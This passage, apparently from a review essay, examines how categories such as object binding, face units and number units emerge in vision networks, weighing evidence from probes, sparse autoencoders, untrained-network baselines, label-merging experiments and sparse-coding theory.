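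They countered this with Gram anchoring. For patches i and j with lists of numbers xᵢ and xⱼ, the Gram matrix contains the similarity

Gᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ.

An extra term in the loss keeps this matrix, G, close to that of an earlier version of the network. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that the lists can still change while the relations between them stay the same. For example, rotating all the lists together leaves G unchanged. In the paper's experiments, this anchoring affected a medium and a large network differently. Predicting the categories in such a network would therefore require knowing its size and how long it was trained, as well as its objective.

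### Which patches belong to one object

To tell two overlapping deer apart, a network must group the patches of each animal together, which is called object binding. A network that can outline the main object in an image may not be able to do this. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for binding by training a readout to decide whether two patches belong to the same object.

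A linear readout is poorly suited to this question. Suppose one number in each patch's list is +1 on a car and −1 on a boat. Two patches of the same object have a sum of +2 or −2, and patches of different objects have a sum of 0. No weighted sum can be high in both of the first cases and low in the last. The product works, because it is +1 for the same object and −1 for different ones. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe,

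p = σ(xᵀWy + b),

where x and y are the lists for the two patches, W holds a trained weight for every product of a number in x with a number in y, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. They trained it on scenes in which people had outlined every object.

Always answering "different" is correct for 72.6 per cent of pairs. The table shows the best layer of each of four transformers in the same size class.

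| Network | Training objective | Accuracy (per cent) | Above 72.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match a teacher across crops and hidden patches | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Supervised | Name the object in ImageNet photographs | 84.2 | 11.6 |
| CLIP | Match photographs with their captions | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| MAE | Fill in the pixels of hidden patches | 76.3 | 3.7 |

The same probe achieved little on MAE, a masked autoencoder, which is the best evidence against the possibility that the probe, with its many adjustable weights, does the grouping itself. The result also suggests that the transformer architecture alone does not make a network bind objects. Li and colleagues did not include an untrained network, which would have tested this more directly. They also used publicly available networks trained on different images, so the table does not isolate the effect of the objective.

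Li and colleagues' explanations for the other three networks are plausible. Crops of one photograph contain the same objects, ImageNet labels name the main object, and captions name several. But they expect binding in general because it should help prediction, and this reason applies to MAE as well. A network should be able to fill in a hidden patch of a red car more easily if it represents which visible patches belong to the car. If MAE had scored 90 per cent, this would have been a natural explanation. They acknowledge that researchers still need to work out how the different objectives produce binding.

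In *Teaching Matters*, however, MAE was one of the networks whose attention maps overlapped with objects about as well as DINO's. A network can apparently separate the foreground from the background even when it is hard to read out which patches belong to the same object.

Li and colleagues also tested whether DINOv2 uses the binding signal. They shuffled the part of each patch's activations that their probe relied on, and the DINO loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This fits the idea that binding helps with the training objective. A stronger test would also shuffle an equally large part of the activations that is unrelated to objects, because almost any damage could raise the loss.

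The probe may detect something less than an object. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that, for DINOv3, the probability of a "same" answer for two patches of the same object fell from 0.69 for close pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. In a separate measurement, accuracy on same-object pairs was 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches and 61.6 per cent for the largest objects. The probe also confused two objects of the same class more often than objects of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points.

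Singal notes that some decline with distance is unsurprising because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. But simple similarity between patches accounted for less than half of the confusion within a class. Singal interprets the signal as a mixture of local coherence and a weaker grouping by class. CLIP showed the same pattern, while MAE was again close to chance, though this comparison used only one layer and one probe per network. The prediction "the network will represent individual objects" would be right for nearby patches but often wrong for distant parts of the same object, such as the two ends of a bus.

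### Searching without a list of categories

Li and colleagues had to decide beforehand to look for "same object". Sparse autoencoders promise to find categories that nobody thought of. The autoencoder receives the list of numbers x from one place in a layer, computes a code z with far more entries than x, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry of the code. These directions form the dictionary. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual objective, which for one list is

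L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large codes, and λ sets how strongly, which pushes most entries to zero.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains a direction for beds, (1, 0), one for lamps, (0, 1), and one for windows, (0.71, 0.71). The window direction with a code of 1 reproduces the activity (0.71, 0.71) exactly, and so do the bed and lamp directions with codes of 0.71 each. The penalty is λ in the first case and 1.42λ in the second, so training favours the window direction. This is correct if the picture shows a window, but wrong if it shows a lamp beside a bed and the network represents the two separately.

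*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a DINOv2 model that represents each patch with 768 numbers, and learned a dictionary of 32,000 entries from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. It limited each token to eight active entries instead of using a penalty. The dictionary reproduced over 88 per cent of the variation in the layer's activity.

Fel and colleagues then asked which entries matter to a simple readout trained on DINOv2 for a further task. The 50 most important entries for outlining objects all responded along edges and contours. For estimating distance, they found entries that responded to converging perspective lines, shadows, or, like high-low frequency detectors, changes in the amount of detail. Hundreds of entries were active only on the register tokens and reflected properties of the whole picture, such as lighting or motion blur.

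The strangest entries helped to classify objects. For rabbits, one of the most important entries was active everywhere in the picture except on the rabbit, and it became inactive when the researchers removed the rabbit. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. A forecaster might well have listed rabbits, ears and fur for a network trained on ImageNet, but probably not "a place without a rabbit in a picture that has one". A related dictionary in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) separated a rabbit's ears, face, body and paws, which are more predictable concepts.

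### Are the dictionary entries real?

One reason for doubt is that dictionaries can change from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different random starting weights on the same layer of a language model. With dictionaries of 131,000 entries, only 30 per cent of the features were shared across runs. The language model was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the autoencoders. If a category appears in one dictionary and not in another, it is hard to say whether a forecast of it was correct.

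Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run and found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. Many unstable features came from small groups of directions that recurred across runs but that each autoencoder divided differently. For example, two autoencoders might both recover a layer's two-dimensional region for furniture people sleep on, but one might split it into beds and sofas and the other into large and small pieces. In that case, predicting the region would be safer than predicting its parts.

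Fel and colleagues made dictionaries more consistent between runs by requiring every entry to be a mixture of activity patterns that the network produces. Consistent dictionaries can still be inaccurate, however, because a method with a strong built-in bias could give the same wrong answer every time.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common interpretability scores do not always clearly distinguish dictionaries of trained language models from those of models with random weights. One possible reason is that the input already has a sparse structure, which random layers largely preserve. For photographs, this would mean that some dictionary entries describe structure in the pictures and do not result from training.

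*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained autoencoders with random baselines. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained versions, and were about as good for editing a network's behaviour. In an artificial test with known features, three of four types of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. The 88 per cent that Fel and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence that their entries match the categories DINOv2 uses.

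Some entries may still be meaningful despite these results. According to the study of random transformers, some features of trained models clearly come from learning, and its criticism applies only to averages that don't distinguish these features from the rest. An "Elsewhere" entry that depends on a rabbit in another part of the picture looks like a good candidate for a learned feature. Building a dictionary from DINOv2's architecture with random weights and looking for entries that behave the same way would test this.

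The remaining objection is to the assumption that activity is a sum of a few directions. Fel and colleagues started from this assumption but found evidence against it. Three of their entries were active across the whole dataset and indicated whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom of the image. The directions also formed clusters, although under the simple theory they would be spread out, almost at right angles to each other. They propose that a patch's activity may instead be a blend of typical examples, such as "rabbit" among animals and "brown" among colours, in which case a category would be a region rather than a direction.

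The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. Fel and colleagues set it to 32,000 entries for DINOv2, so counting the entries cannot test a prediction of how many categories the network would form.

### Matching concepts across networks

Researchers can also look for categories by comparing networks. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searches for units that respond alike in several networks, one of which generates images while the others analyse them. The method compares where each unit responds in 1,600 images made by the generator. Two units from different networks match if each is among the other's five closest counterparts. A Rosetta neuron is a unit of the generator that has a match in every other network. One group of these neurons responds to faces.

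Generating a picture of a face and analysing one are quite different tasks, so a shared unit for faces suggests that the category does not depend on the details of either. But the matching rule compares units only with one another, so even in unrelated networks the most similar pair would count as a match, however weak the resemblance. The number of matches is therefore hard to interpret without a minimum level of similarity or a comparison with untrained networks. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives newer examples, matching units in image-generating transformers of four sizes with units in networks trained on captions.

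*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a single code to rebuild the activity of several networks, each through its own dictionary. An entry that helps rebuild the activity of all of them is a candidate for a shared concept, even if no single unit represents it. However, the method favours shared entries by design. The networks also receive the same photographs, so an entry for bright pictures could help rebuild every network's activity simply because brightness affects any network, including an untrained one.

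### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the much broader Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data and objective. The proposed reason is that they all approach a shared statistical model of the world. If this is right, the objective should have less effect on the categories that form as networks get larger.

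The evidence comes from measures of similarity between whole layers. One measure compares nearest neighbours. For a photograph of a bedroom, it finds the ten photographs that produce the most similar activity in network A, then does the same in network B. If four photographs appear on both lists, the score for the bedroom photograph is 0.4. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities between all pairs of images, including very different ones.

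*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, challenges this evidence. Comparisons often use the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs and two 24-layer networks have 576, so the best score tends to rise with size by chance alone. Gröger and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the data, which destroys any real correspondence, and corrected the scores for it. The growth in CKA and similar measures then largely disappeared, but the growth in shared neighbours remained, according to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026). Larger networks increasingly place the same pictures close together, but the distances they assign still differ.

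Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed a real trend. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can make the growth in CKA disappear, and they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to.

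Even solid evidence that networks converge would not show that they are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference and argues that some of the agreement may come from spurious correlations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and data. The result may not hold for vision networks, but it shows that a high CKA score does not require any learned category.

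These measures also give little information about particular categories. Two networks could place the same bedrooms close together, one because of the beds and the other because of the wallpaper. Rotating a layer leaves every distance between its lists of numbers unchanged. Both measures would therefore show perfect agreement between the original scene network and the version that Bau and colleagues rotated, even though the rotation removed most of its concept detectors.

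### When different objectives give the same category

Suppose two networks have the same architecture and train on the same photographs, but one learns to name scenes and the other learns to match crops. If both acquire a direction for beds, then "bed" belongs to the set C(O, D, A, P) for both values of O. Explaining the category by scene naming alone would then be incomplete, because the category also arises in a network that wasn't trained to name scenes.

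The networks might share the category because both were trained on many photographs of beds. The architecture might contribute by making some patterns easy to learn. The two objectives might also have something in common, since naming a bedroom and matching two crops of it both favour features that stay the same across different views. A more abstract description of the objective could therefore still predict the bed category.

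A shared category also doesn't prove that the objective was irrelevant, because different objectives can produce the same category. Scene labels may have produced the bed direction in one network and crop matching in the other, while a third objective might have produced none. MAE's weak binding suggests that such cases exist.

Categories that most networks share are easy to predict, but we learn little about the objective from them. Someone who knows that most trained transformers separate the foreground from the background can predict that the next one will too, without knowing how it was trained. Knowing the objective can improve a prediction only where networks differ. Predicting that MAE would have the weakest binding, before anyone had tested the four transformers, would have been more impressive, though a random guess would have been right one time in four.

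Separating the explanations requires networks that differ in one respect at a time. Researchers could combine two objectives with two versions of the same photographs, one intact and one with the beds cropped out, and train transformers from several random starts on each of the four combinations. If bed directions appeared under both objectives but only with the intact photographs, the images would be the better predictor. The objective would be the better predictor if the directions appeared only in the networks trained to match crops.

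## Experiment: changing the labels, the images or the random start

Many of the networks compared so far differed in their training images or procedures as well as their objectives. A controlled experiment changes only the objective and keeps everything else the same. Researchers can also change only the images or only the random start.

Deleting every photograph of a bed also makes the training set smaller, so the comparison network's training set should omit an equal number of other photographs. Each version also needs several training runs with different random starts, because a difference between two single networks could come from the random start alone.

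### Merging the labels

Labels are the easiest thing to change, since the photographs can stay the same. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, used WordNet, a tree of word meanings, to sort ImageNet's photographs under 127 broad labels instead of the usual 1,000. They trained an AlexNet on the broad labels from random weights. If a macaque is now labelled "monkey", the loss −ln p depends only on the probability the network gives "monkey", so the objective does not directly favour telling macaques from other monkeys.

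To test whether the network could still tell the finer classes apart, Huh and colleagues looked for the photographs that produced the most similar activity in a late layer and checked whether they belonged to the same original class. The test covered only the 935 original classes that were not among the 127 labels. Accuracy was about 15 per cent lower than for a network trained on all 1,000 labels, so the network had kept much of the information that separates the finer classes. But two photographs of macaques may also resemble each other in colour and background, so a comparison with an untrained network would be needed to show how much of the accuracy came from training.

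Much broader labels work less well. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Coarse Labels* (2020) used only 11 labels for ImageNet, one of which covers 118 kinds of dog. Training on these labels alone separated the 1,000 fine classes worse than instance classification, a self-supervised objective that trains the network to tell each photograph from all the others. With instance classification alone, the photograph most similar to a given one belonged to the same fine class 42.8 per cent of the time. Adding the 11 labels raised this to 51.4 per cent, so the broad labels evidently helped the network make distinctions that it could not learn from them alone.

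In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five, each combining two classes that have little in common, such as airplanes and dogs or cats and ships. They trained a convolutional network called ResNet-18 on the five labels until it made no errors on the training photographs. The activity in its last layer before the output then formed five tight clusters, an effect known as neural collapse. Within each cluster, the two original classes were still separate.

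Yang and colleagues measured this by compressing the activity to two dimensions and using a standard algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two. A linear readout trained on the ten resulting groups identified the original classes of new photographs with over 93 per cent accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They had to specify in advance that there were ten classes, and they matched the groups to class names afterwards by choosing the match with the highest score. The separation was still there after 1,000 passes through the photographs.

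Airplanes and dogs share almost no visible feature that ships and cats lack. To recognise "airplane or dog", a network more or less has to recognise airplanes and dogs separately and then combine the results, so the objective indirectly rewarded the ten categories that the network learned. A forecaster who had the labels and the photographs could have predicted both the airplane and dog categories from this argument. But the labels did not require airplanes and dogs to still be separate in the last layer, since the network could have combined them earlier.

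If this argument is right, merging classes that look alike should give a different result, because a single detector could detect them all. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups of related things. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 groups, the network mixed up bicycles with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters, although it kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses and trains. When they merged the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better.

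Another experiment split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two, giving 20 labels. Early in training, the activity formed ten clusters instead of 20, and traces of the ten remained at the end. This happened because recognising the ten real classes removes most of the loss. A network that assigns equal probability to all 20 labels has a loss of ln 20 = 3.00. One that recognises the real class but assigns equal probability to its two halves has a loss of ln 2 = 0.69, and it can reduce this further only by memorising individual photographs.

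The architecture still matters. Yang and colleagues found the finer clusters in ResNet and DenseNet, another convolutional design, but not in VGG. In ResNet, the learning rate and other training settings affected how clear the clusters were. The argument about airplanes and dogs applies equally to VGG, so we cannot use it to predict whether the categories will still be present in the last layer.

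Training on fine labels can also produce broad categories. Huh and colleagues found that a network trained on all 1,000 labels tended to confuse birds with other birds and mammals with other mammals. It showed no such tendency for tools or home appliances, whose members look less alike. Someone who knew only the fine labels and the photographs could reasonably predict a category for birds but not for tools.

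### Photographs without faces

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, changed the images instead. ImageNet has no label for faces, but many of its photographs contain them. A face-detection program and two people searched the collection for faces of humans and other primates, including drawings, and the researchers deleted the photographs that contained any. They also dropped classes with fewer than 640 remaining photographs, then trained an AlexNet on the final set of 662,619 photographs in 736 classes.

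Next, they measured the average response of each channel in the fifth layer to 204 kinds of object and to faces. They counted a channel as face-selective if faces produced its highest response, significantly above the runner-up. Two of the 256 channels passed, compared with four in a standard AlexNet. Selectivity was much weaker without faces in training. On average, the response to faces was 1.29 times the response to the runner-up, compared with 3.63 times in the standard network. The standard network's most face-selective channels also responded more to upright faces than to inverted ones, but the face-deprived network's did not.

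Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that they predicted face selectivity might develop without any experience of faces. This is a weak prediction. Every channel responds most to some category, and if these categories were spread evenly over all 205, about 1.2 of the 256 channels would respond most to faces. The significance test makes the criterion stricter, but counting the channels for bowling pins or bicycles in the same way would show whether two face-selective channels is an unusual number.

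The face-deprived network was slightly better than the standard one at telling people apart, with 69.3 per cent accuracy against 65.9. This is weak evidence of what the network had learned, because Xu and colleagues first trained a readout on photographs of the same people. The readout's first layer alone had about 177 million weights, enough to learn much of the task itself.

The standard network was also trained on nearly twice as many photographs and 264 more classes, so the absence of faces may not be the only reason for the weaker selectivity. Xu and colleagues attribute the face channels to features that the network learned from other objects. That explanation requires the channels to be absent before training, and comparing two trained networks cannot show whether they were.

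### Faces before any training

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) tested AlexNets with random weights on grey photographs of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They treated every position in a channel's map as a separate unit, so the fifth layer had 43,264 units. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more strongly to faces than to the other images (P < 0.001).

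Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units in the fifth layer passed the test. About 22 would have passed by chance if the responses had nothing to do with the pictures, so testing thousands of units does not fully explain the result. The units also responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, which suggests that they depend on the overall arrangement of a face. An earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (Song, Baek and colleagues, 2020), reported face units in an AlexNet with randomly shuffled weights, using 15 other image classes for comparison.

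Random weights can do this because each unit in a late layer combines many lower units at random. Among tens of thousands of combinations, some will happen to fit the light and dark areas of a face. Baek and colleagues found similar units for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including a flower called the gazania. Classes tended to have more of these units if their photographs produced activity in the untrained network that was similar within the class and different from that of other classes. The correlation was 0.585, so this clustering, which involves no training objective, accounts for about a third of the variation in the number of units.

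The criterion is lenient, however, because a unit can pass if it responds slightly but consistently more to faces, even if it also responds strongly to many other things. Gale and colleagues raised a similar objection about units in trained networks.

Baek and colleagues then trained the networks on three sets of photographs. The face units became less selective after training on either 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces or the ordinary ImageNet. They became more selective only when the researchers added face photographs to the training set. The weak face channels in Xu and colleagues' network could therefore be left over from its initial random weights. They could also be new, because Baek and colleagues found that the face units in untrained networks were not concentrated in particular channels, so averaging over a whole channel might hide them. Applying Xu and colleagues'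 criterion to the same network before and after training would show whether the channels were there from the start.

### Number units and a criterion that changes with the sample

The number of objects in a picture raises the same problem. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported units tuned to number in a network trained only to recognise objects. Each unit responded most to a preferred number of dots and less to numbers further from it.

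*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the test, which used 336 pictures of 1 to 30 dots or shapes. In one of the three sets of pictures, the dots varied randomly in size and spacing. The other two sets controlled for features that usually change with number, such as total area. A unit counted as number-selective if its response depended significantly on the number (p < 0.01) but not on the set or any interaction between the two (p > 0.01 for both). Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 3,601 (9.6 per cent) passed.

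Zhang and Wu applied the test to the same architecture with random weights, and 12.8 per cent of its units passed. They also repeated the test on the trained network with more pictures. The original study used seven pictures for each combination of number and set. With 20, about 2 per cent of the units still passed, and with 80 none did. Zhang and Wu concluded that the number units were an artefact of using too few pictures.

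That conclusion is too strong. Chance alone would make a unit appear to depend on number about 1 per cent of the time, far less than 9.6 per cent. The number of units falls with more pictures because the criterion also requires a *lack* of evidence that the set matters. Suppose a unit depends strongly on the number of dots and slightly on their size. With seven pictures per combination, the test may miss the effect of size, and the unit passes. With 80, the small effect becomes significant and the unit fails, although it responds as before.

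Units can pass the strict version of the test. When Zhang and Wu trained the same architecture to name the number of dots, about 60 per cent of its units passed, even with 100 pictures per combination. Training on object recognition had therefore not produced units that respond to number regardless of how the dots look. It may still have produced many units that depend mostly on number, but networks with random weights had such units too, so the training objective doesn't explain them.

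Kim and colleagues confirmed in 2021 that number-selective units occur in untrained networks. According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, their study and the one by Nasr and colleagues both showed that such units can arise from summing units whose activity rises with number and units whose activity falls. Suppose one unit gives 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3 for one to five dots, and another gives 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. Their sum is 4, 5, 6, 5 and 4, which peaks at three dots. With thousands of random sums, some will peak at other numbers. A later paper, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, also treats number units as occurring with or without training.

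### What training adds

Training can reduce the number of selective units while sharpening their tuning, so a count alone can understate its effect. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 7.7 per cent of units in untrained AlexNets were number-selective, compared with 5.7 per cent after training on ImageNet. The selective units were more sharply tuned after training, with an average selectivity index of 0.948, compared with 0.569 before. A linear readout's accuracy in judging which of two pictures had more dots barely changed, from 84.5 per cent before training to 85.4 per cent after.

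The trained and untrained networks differed on a harder task. Cho and colleagues showed them pairs of pictures with black and white dots and trained a readout to choose the picture with the higher proportion of white dots. In some pairs, the correct picture had fewer white dots than the other; for example, three out of four is a higher proportion than five out of ten. On these pairs, the readout scored 49.9 per cent with the untrained network, which is no better than guessing, and 60.6 per cent with the trained one.

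To explain the difference, Cho and colleagues looked at directions instead of single units. They found the directions along which a layer's activity changes with the number of dots and those along which it changes with the proportion of white. For one direction of each kind, u and v, both of length 1, the angle θ between them is given by

cos θ = |u · v|.

If u is (1, 0) and v is (0.71, 0.71), the angle between them is 45 degrees, and a change in proportion also shifts the activity along the number direction, which would not happen at 90 degrees. Training on ImageNet increased the angle in all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues tested. Editing the activity of trained networks to widen the angle also made it possible to remove one quantity with less damage to the other.

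They then varied the training of AlexNet while keeping the architecture the same and matching the starting weights. Two self-supervised objectives, which use no labels, widened the angle. Training on the same photographs with shuffled labels made it narrower than in the untrained network. Shuffled labels are unrelated to what the photographs show, so the network can fit them only by memorising photographs. The objective therefore made a clear difference to the angle even though the photographs were the same.

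The training images also affected how much networks separated number from proportion. Using one self-supervised objective, Cho and colleagues trained networks on artificial pictures of random noise, striped gratings, patterns with some of the statistics of photographs, and shapes drawn by small graphics programs. Separation increased in that order, and the program-drawn shapes produced more of it than self-supervised training on photographs did. A network therefore doesn't need to see real objects to separate the two quantities.

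Separation alone did not predict every result. A network trained on noise scored 72.5 per cent on the conflicting pairs, better than the network trained on ImageNet, but only 52.3 per cent when the two cues agreed. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* also found that trained and untrained AlexNets differ in how groups of units represent number in pictures of real scenes.

Under some tests, training makes a larger difference to faces and other everyday categories. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle trained an AlexNet on ImageNet with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised objective that makes the output numbers as independent of one another as possible. They treat it as contrastive, although it doesn't directly push apart the outputs for different photographs. They looked for units that responded significantly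 more to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to other things.

In one late layer of the trained network, 35.7 per cent of units were selective for one of these four categories, compared with 14.6 per cent in an untrained network. The trained network's units kept their preferences when tested on a different collection of pictures, but the untrained network's units did not. Prince and colleagues also found units for all four categories after training on the same photographs with ImageNet labels or with another contrastive objective, although that contrastive objective gave fewer units for bodies. These categories therefore seem to depend more on the photographs, and on the network being trained at all, than on the particular objective.

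The failure of the untrained units conflicts with Baek and colleagues' result that random units still preferred faces in four new sets of face pictures. The results may differ because the new collection in the contrastive study also changed the non-face objects, from only cars and guitars to many kinds. A random unit might prefer faces to guitars because of a shape that faces share with teapots, in which case it might not prefer faces to teapots.

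The table compares the untrained and trained networks in each study. The criteria differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Source | Category | Selective units before training | After training on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu; Nasr and colleagues | Number of dots | 12.8 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| Cho and colleagues | Number of dots | 7.7 per cent | 5.7 per cent |
| Baek and colleagues | Faces | 4,267 units, pooled over networks | 3,561 units, pooled over networks |
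| Prince and colleagues | Faces, bodies, scenes or words | 14.6 per cent | 35.7 per cent |

A bed unit found by any of these criteria would need the same comparison before anyone could attribute it to scene naming. The comparison should cover how many such units there are, how selective they are, and whether their selectivity persists with new pictures.

Prince and colleagues switched off the face units throughout their trained network and measured the loss of accuracy for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then did the same for scene, body and word units. Across classes, the losses in accuracy from removing different groups had an average correlation of only 0.02, which suggests that the four groups do different work. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* (Janini and Cichy, 2026) found that face and scene units in self-supervised networks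 also reproduced most of the finer preferences of the corresponding brain regions, such as those for curved shapes or large objects.

Whether a network divides its units between two tasks may depend on how much the tasks have in common. *A tale of two lexica* describes an experiment by Dobs and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same architecture, one to categorise faces and the other objects. Each network did worse on the task it was not trained for than the network trained for that task, so features that suit one task do not necessarily suit the other. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that parts of small artificial networks specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and more readily when the network had few resources. Building a network in separate modules did not guarantee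 specialisation.

### Changing only the random start

When only the random start changes, any difference in the categories must come from that start or from later chance events in training. Li and colleagues found that most units in the deeper layers of one network had no close counterpart in another.

How much two networks agree also depends on how their units are matched. One method Li and colleagues used pairs each unit in network A with a different unit in network B to maximize the total correlation. Suppose unit A1 has correlations of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has correlations of 0.85 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both units in A are most similar to B1, but only one can be paired with it. The method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because this gives a total of 1.65, compared with 1.0 for the alternative.

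Even the best pairing of units can miss a shared category. If network A has one unit for beds and network B has separate units for pillows and headboards, no single unit in B will match the bed unit well. Li and colleagues therefore also used a method that predicts a unit in one network from a few units in the other, and a third that matches groups of units with groups. Some features that look unique to one network may be present in the other as a combination of units.

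Counting how often a category appears across networks doesn't require matching their units. Xu and colleagues trained five more networks on images without faces, and each had one or two face-selective channels, so all six networks had at least one. Six networks are too few for a confident forecast, because even if only 61 per cent of such networks developed a face channel, six out of six would happen about one time in 20. The standard AlexNet in their comparison was a single downloaded network, so it is also unclear how much its four face channels would vary between training runs.

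The number of units can vary considerably even when every network has the category. Baek and colleagues' 100 untrained networks averaged 250 face units, with a standard deviation of 63. It would not be unusual for one network to have 190 face units and another 310, so an experimenter who trained one network on each of two objectives could easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the objective.

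## Theory: features derived from the objective and the image statistics

Training many networks can show how often a category appears, but Hempel and Oppenheim's standard requires a law from which someone could derive the category without training any of them. Researchers have derived some properties of trained networks from the objective, sometimes combined with facts about the images. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) compares theories of deep learning and notes that each reveals a real mechanism but relies on its own modelling assumptions. For instance, a theorem about very wide networks may explain why training succeeds but not how they learn features.

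### Edge filters from a sparse code

Simple cells are neurons in the first visual area of the cortex that respond to patterns of light and dark in a small part of the visual field. Each cell responds most strongly to a particular orientation and a limited range of scales, much like an edge filter in a network's first layer. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to obtain such filters from an objective and a set of photographs.

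They assume that a small patch of a photograph, I, is a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ. The patterns are the same for every patch, and the coefficients aᵢ give the amount of each. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, write the objective as

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σᵢ),

where the first sum runs over the pixels, σᵢ is the typical size of aᵢ, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity cost, for which they tried several functions S, including ln(1 + x²), with similar results. Sparse autoencoders have the same kind of objective but apply it to a network's activity instead of to pixels.

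If σᵢ is 1, a code with a single coefficient of 1 has a cost of ln 2 = 0.69, while a code with four coefficients of 0.5 has a cost of 4 ln 1.25 = 0.89. The first code has the lower cost even though the squared coefficients add up to 1 in both.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes in the American Northwest. For each patch, the algorithm found the coefficients that minimized the objective, and it periodically adjusted the patterns to lower the objective's average value. The patterns began as random noise, but after about 400,000 patches, most resembled short edges or stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale.

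Principal components analysis, an older method, instead produces waves that extend across the whole patch when applied to the same kind of photographs. It finds patterns at right angles to one another that capture as much of the variation in brightness as possible, using only the correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations depend mainly on how far apart two pixels are, because an edge can occur anywhere in a patch, and this dependence on distance produces the waves.

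An edge is a sum of many such waves that line up at one place. Pairwise correlations record how strong each wave is but not how the waves line up. Olshausen and Field point out that scrambling the alignment while keeping the strengths turns a photograph into noise without edges, yet its principal components look identical. They also generated a new image from a drawing of squiggly lines, matching the statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart, and the lines disappeared. When they instead matched the statistics of three-by-three blocks of pixels, short oriented lines came back.

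The sparsity penalty is sensitive to this alignment because representing one edge takes many waves but only one edge-shaped filter, so using the filter gives a lower penalty. This argument depends on the photographs as much as on the objective, as Olshausen and Field's tests on artificial images show. The same algorithm learned single pixels from images made of a few isolated bright pixels, and gratings (regular stripes across the whole picture) from images made of a few gratings. Someone who knew only the formula for E could not have predicted which of these features the algorithm would learn.

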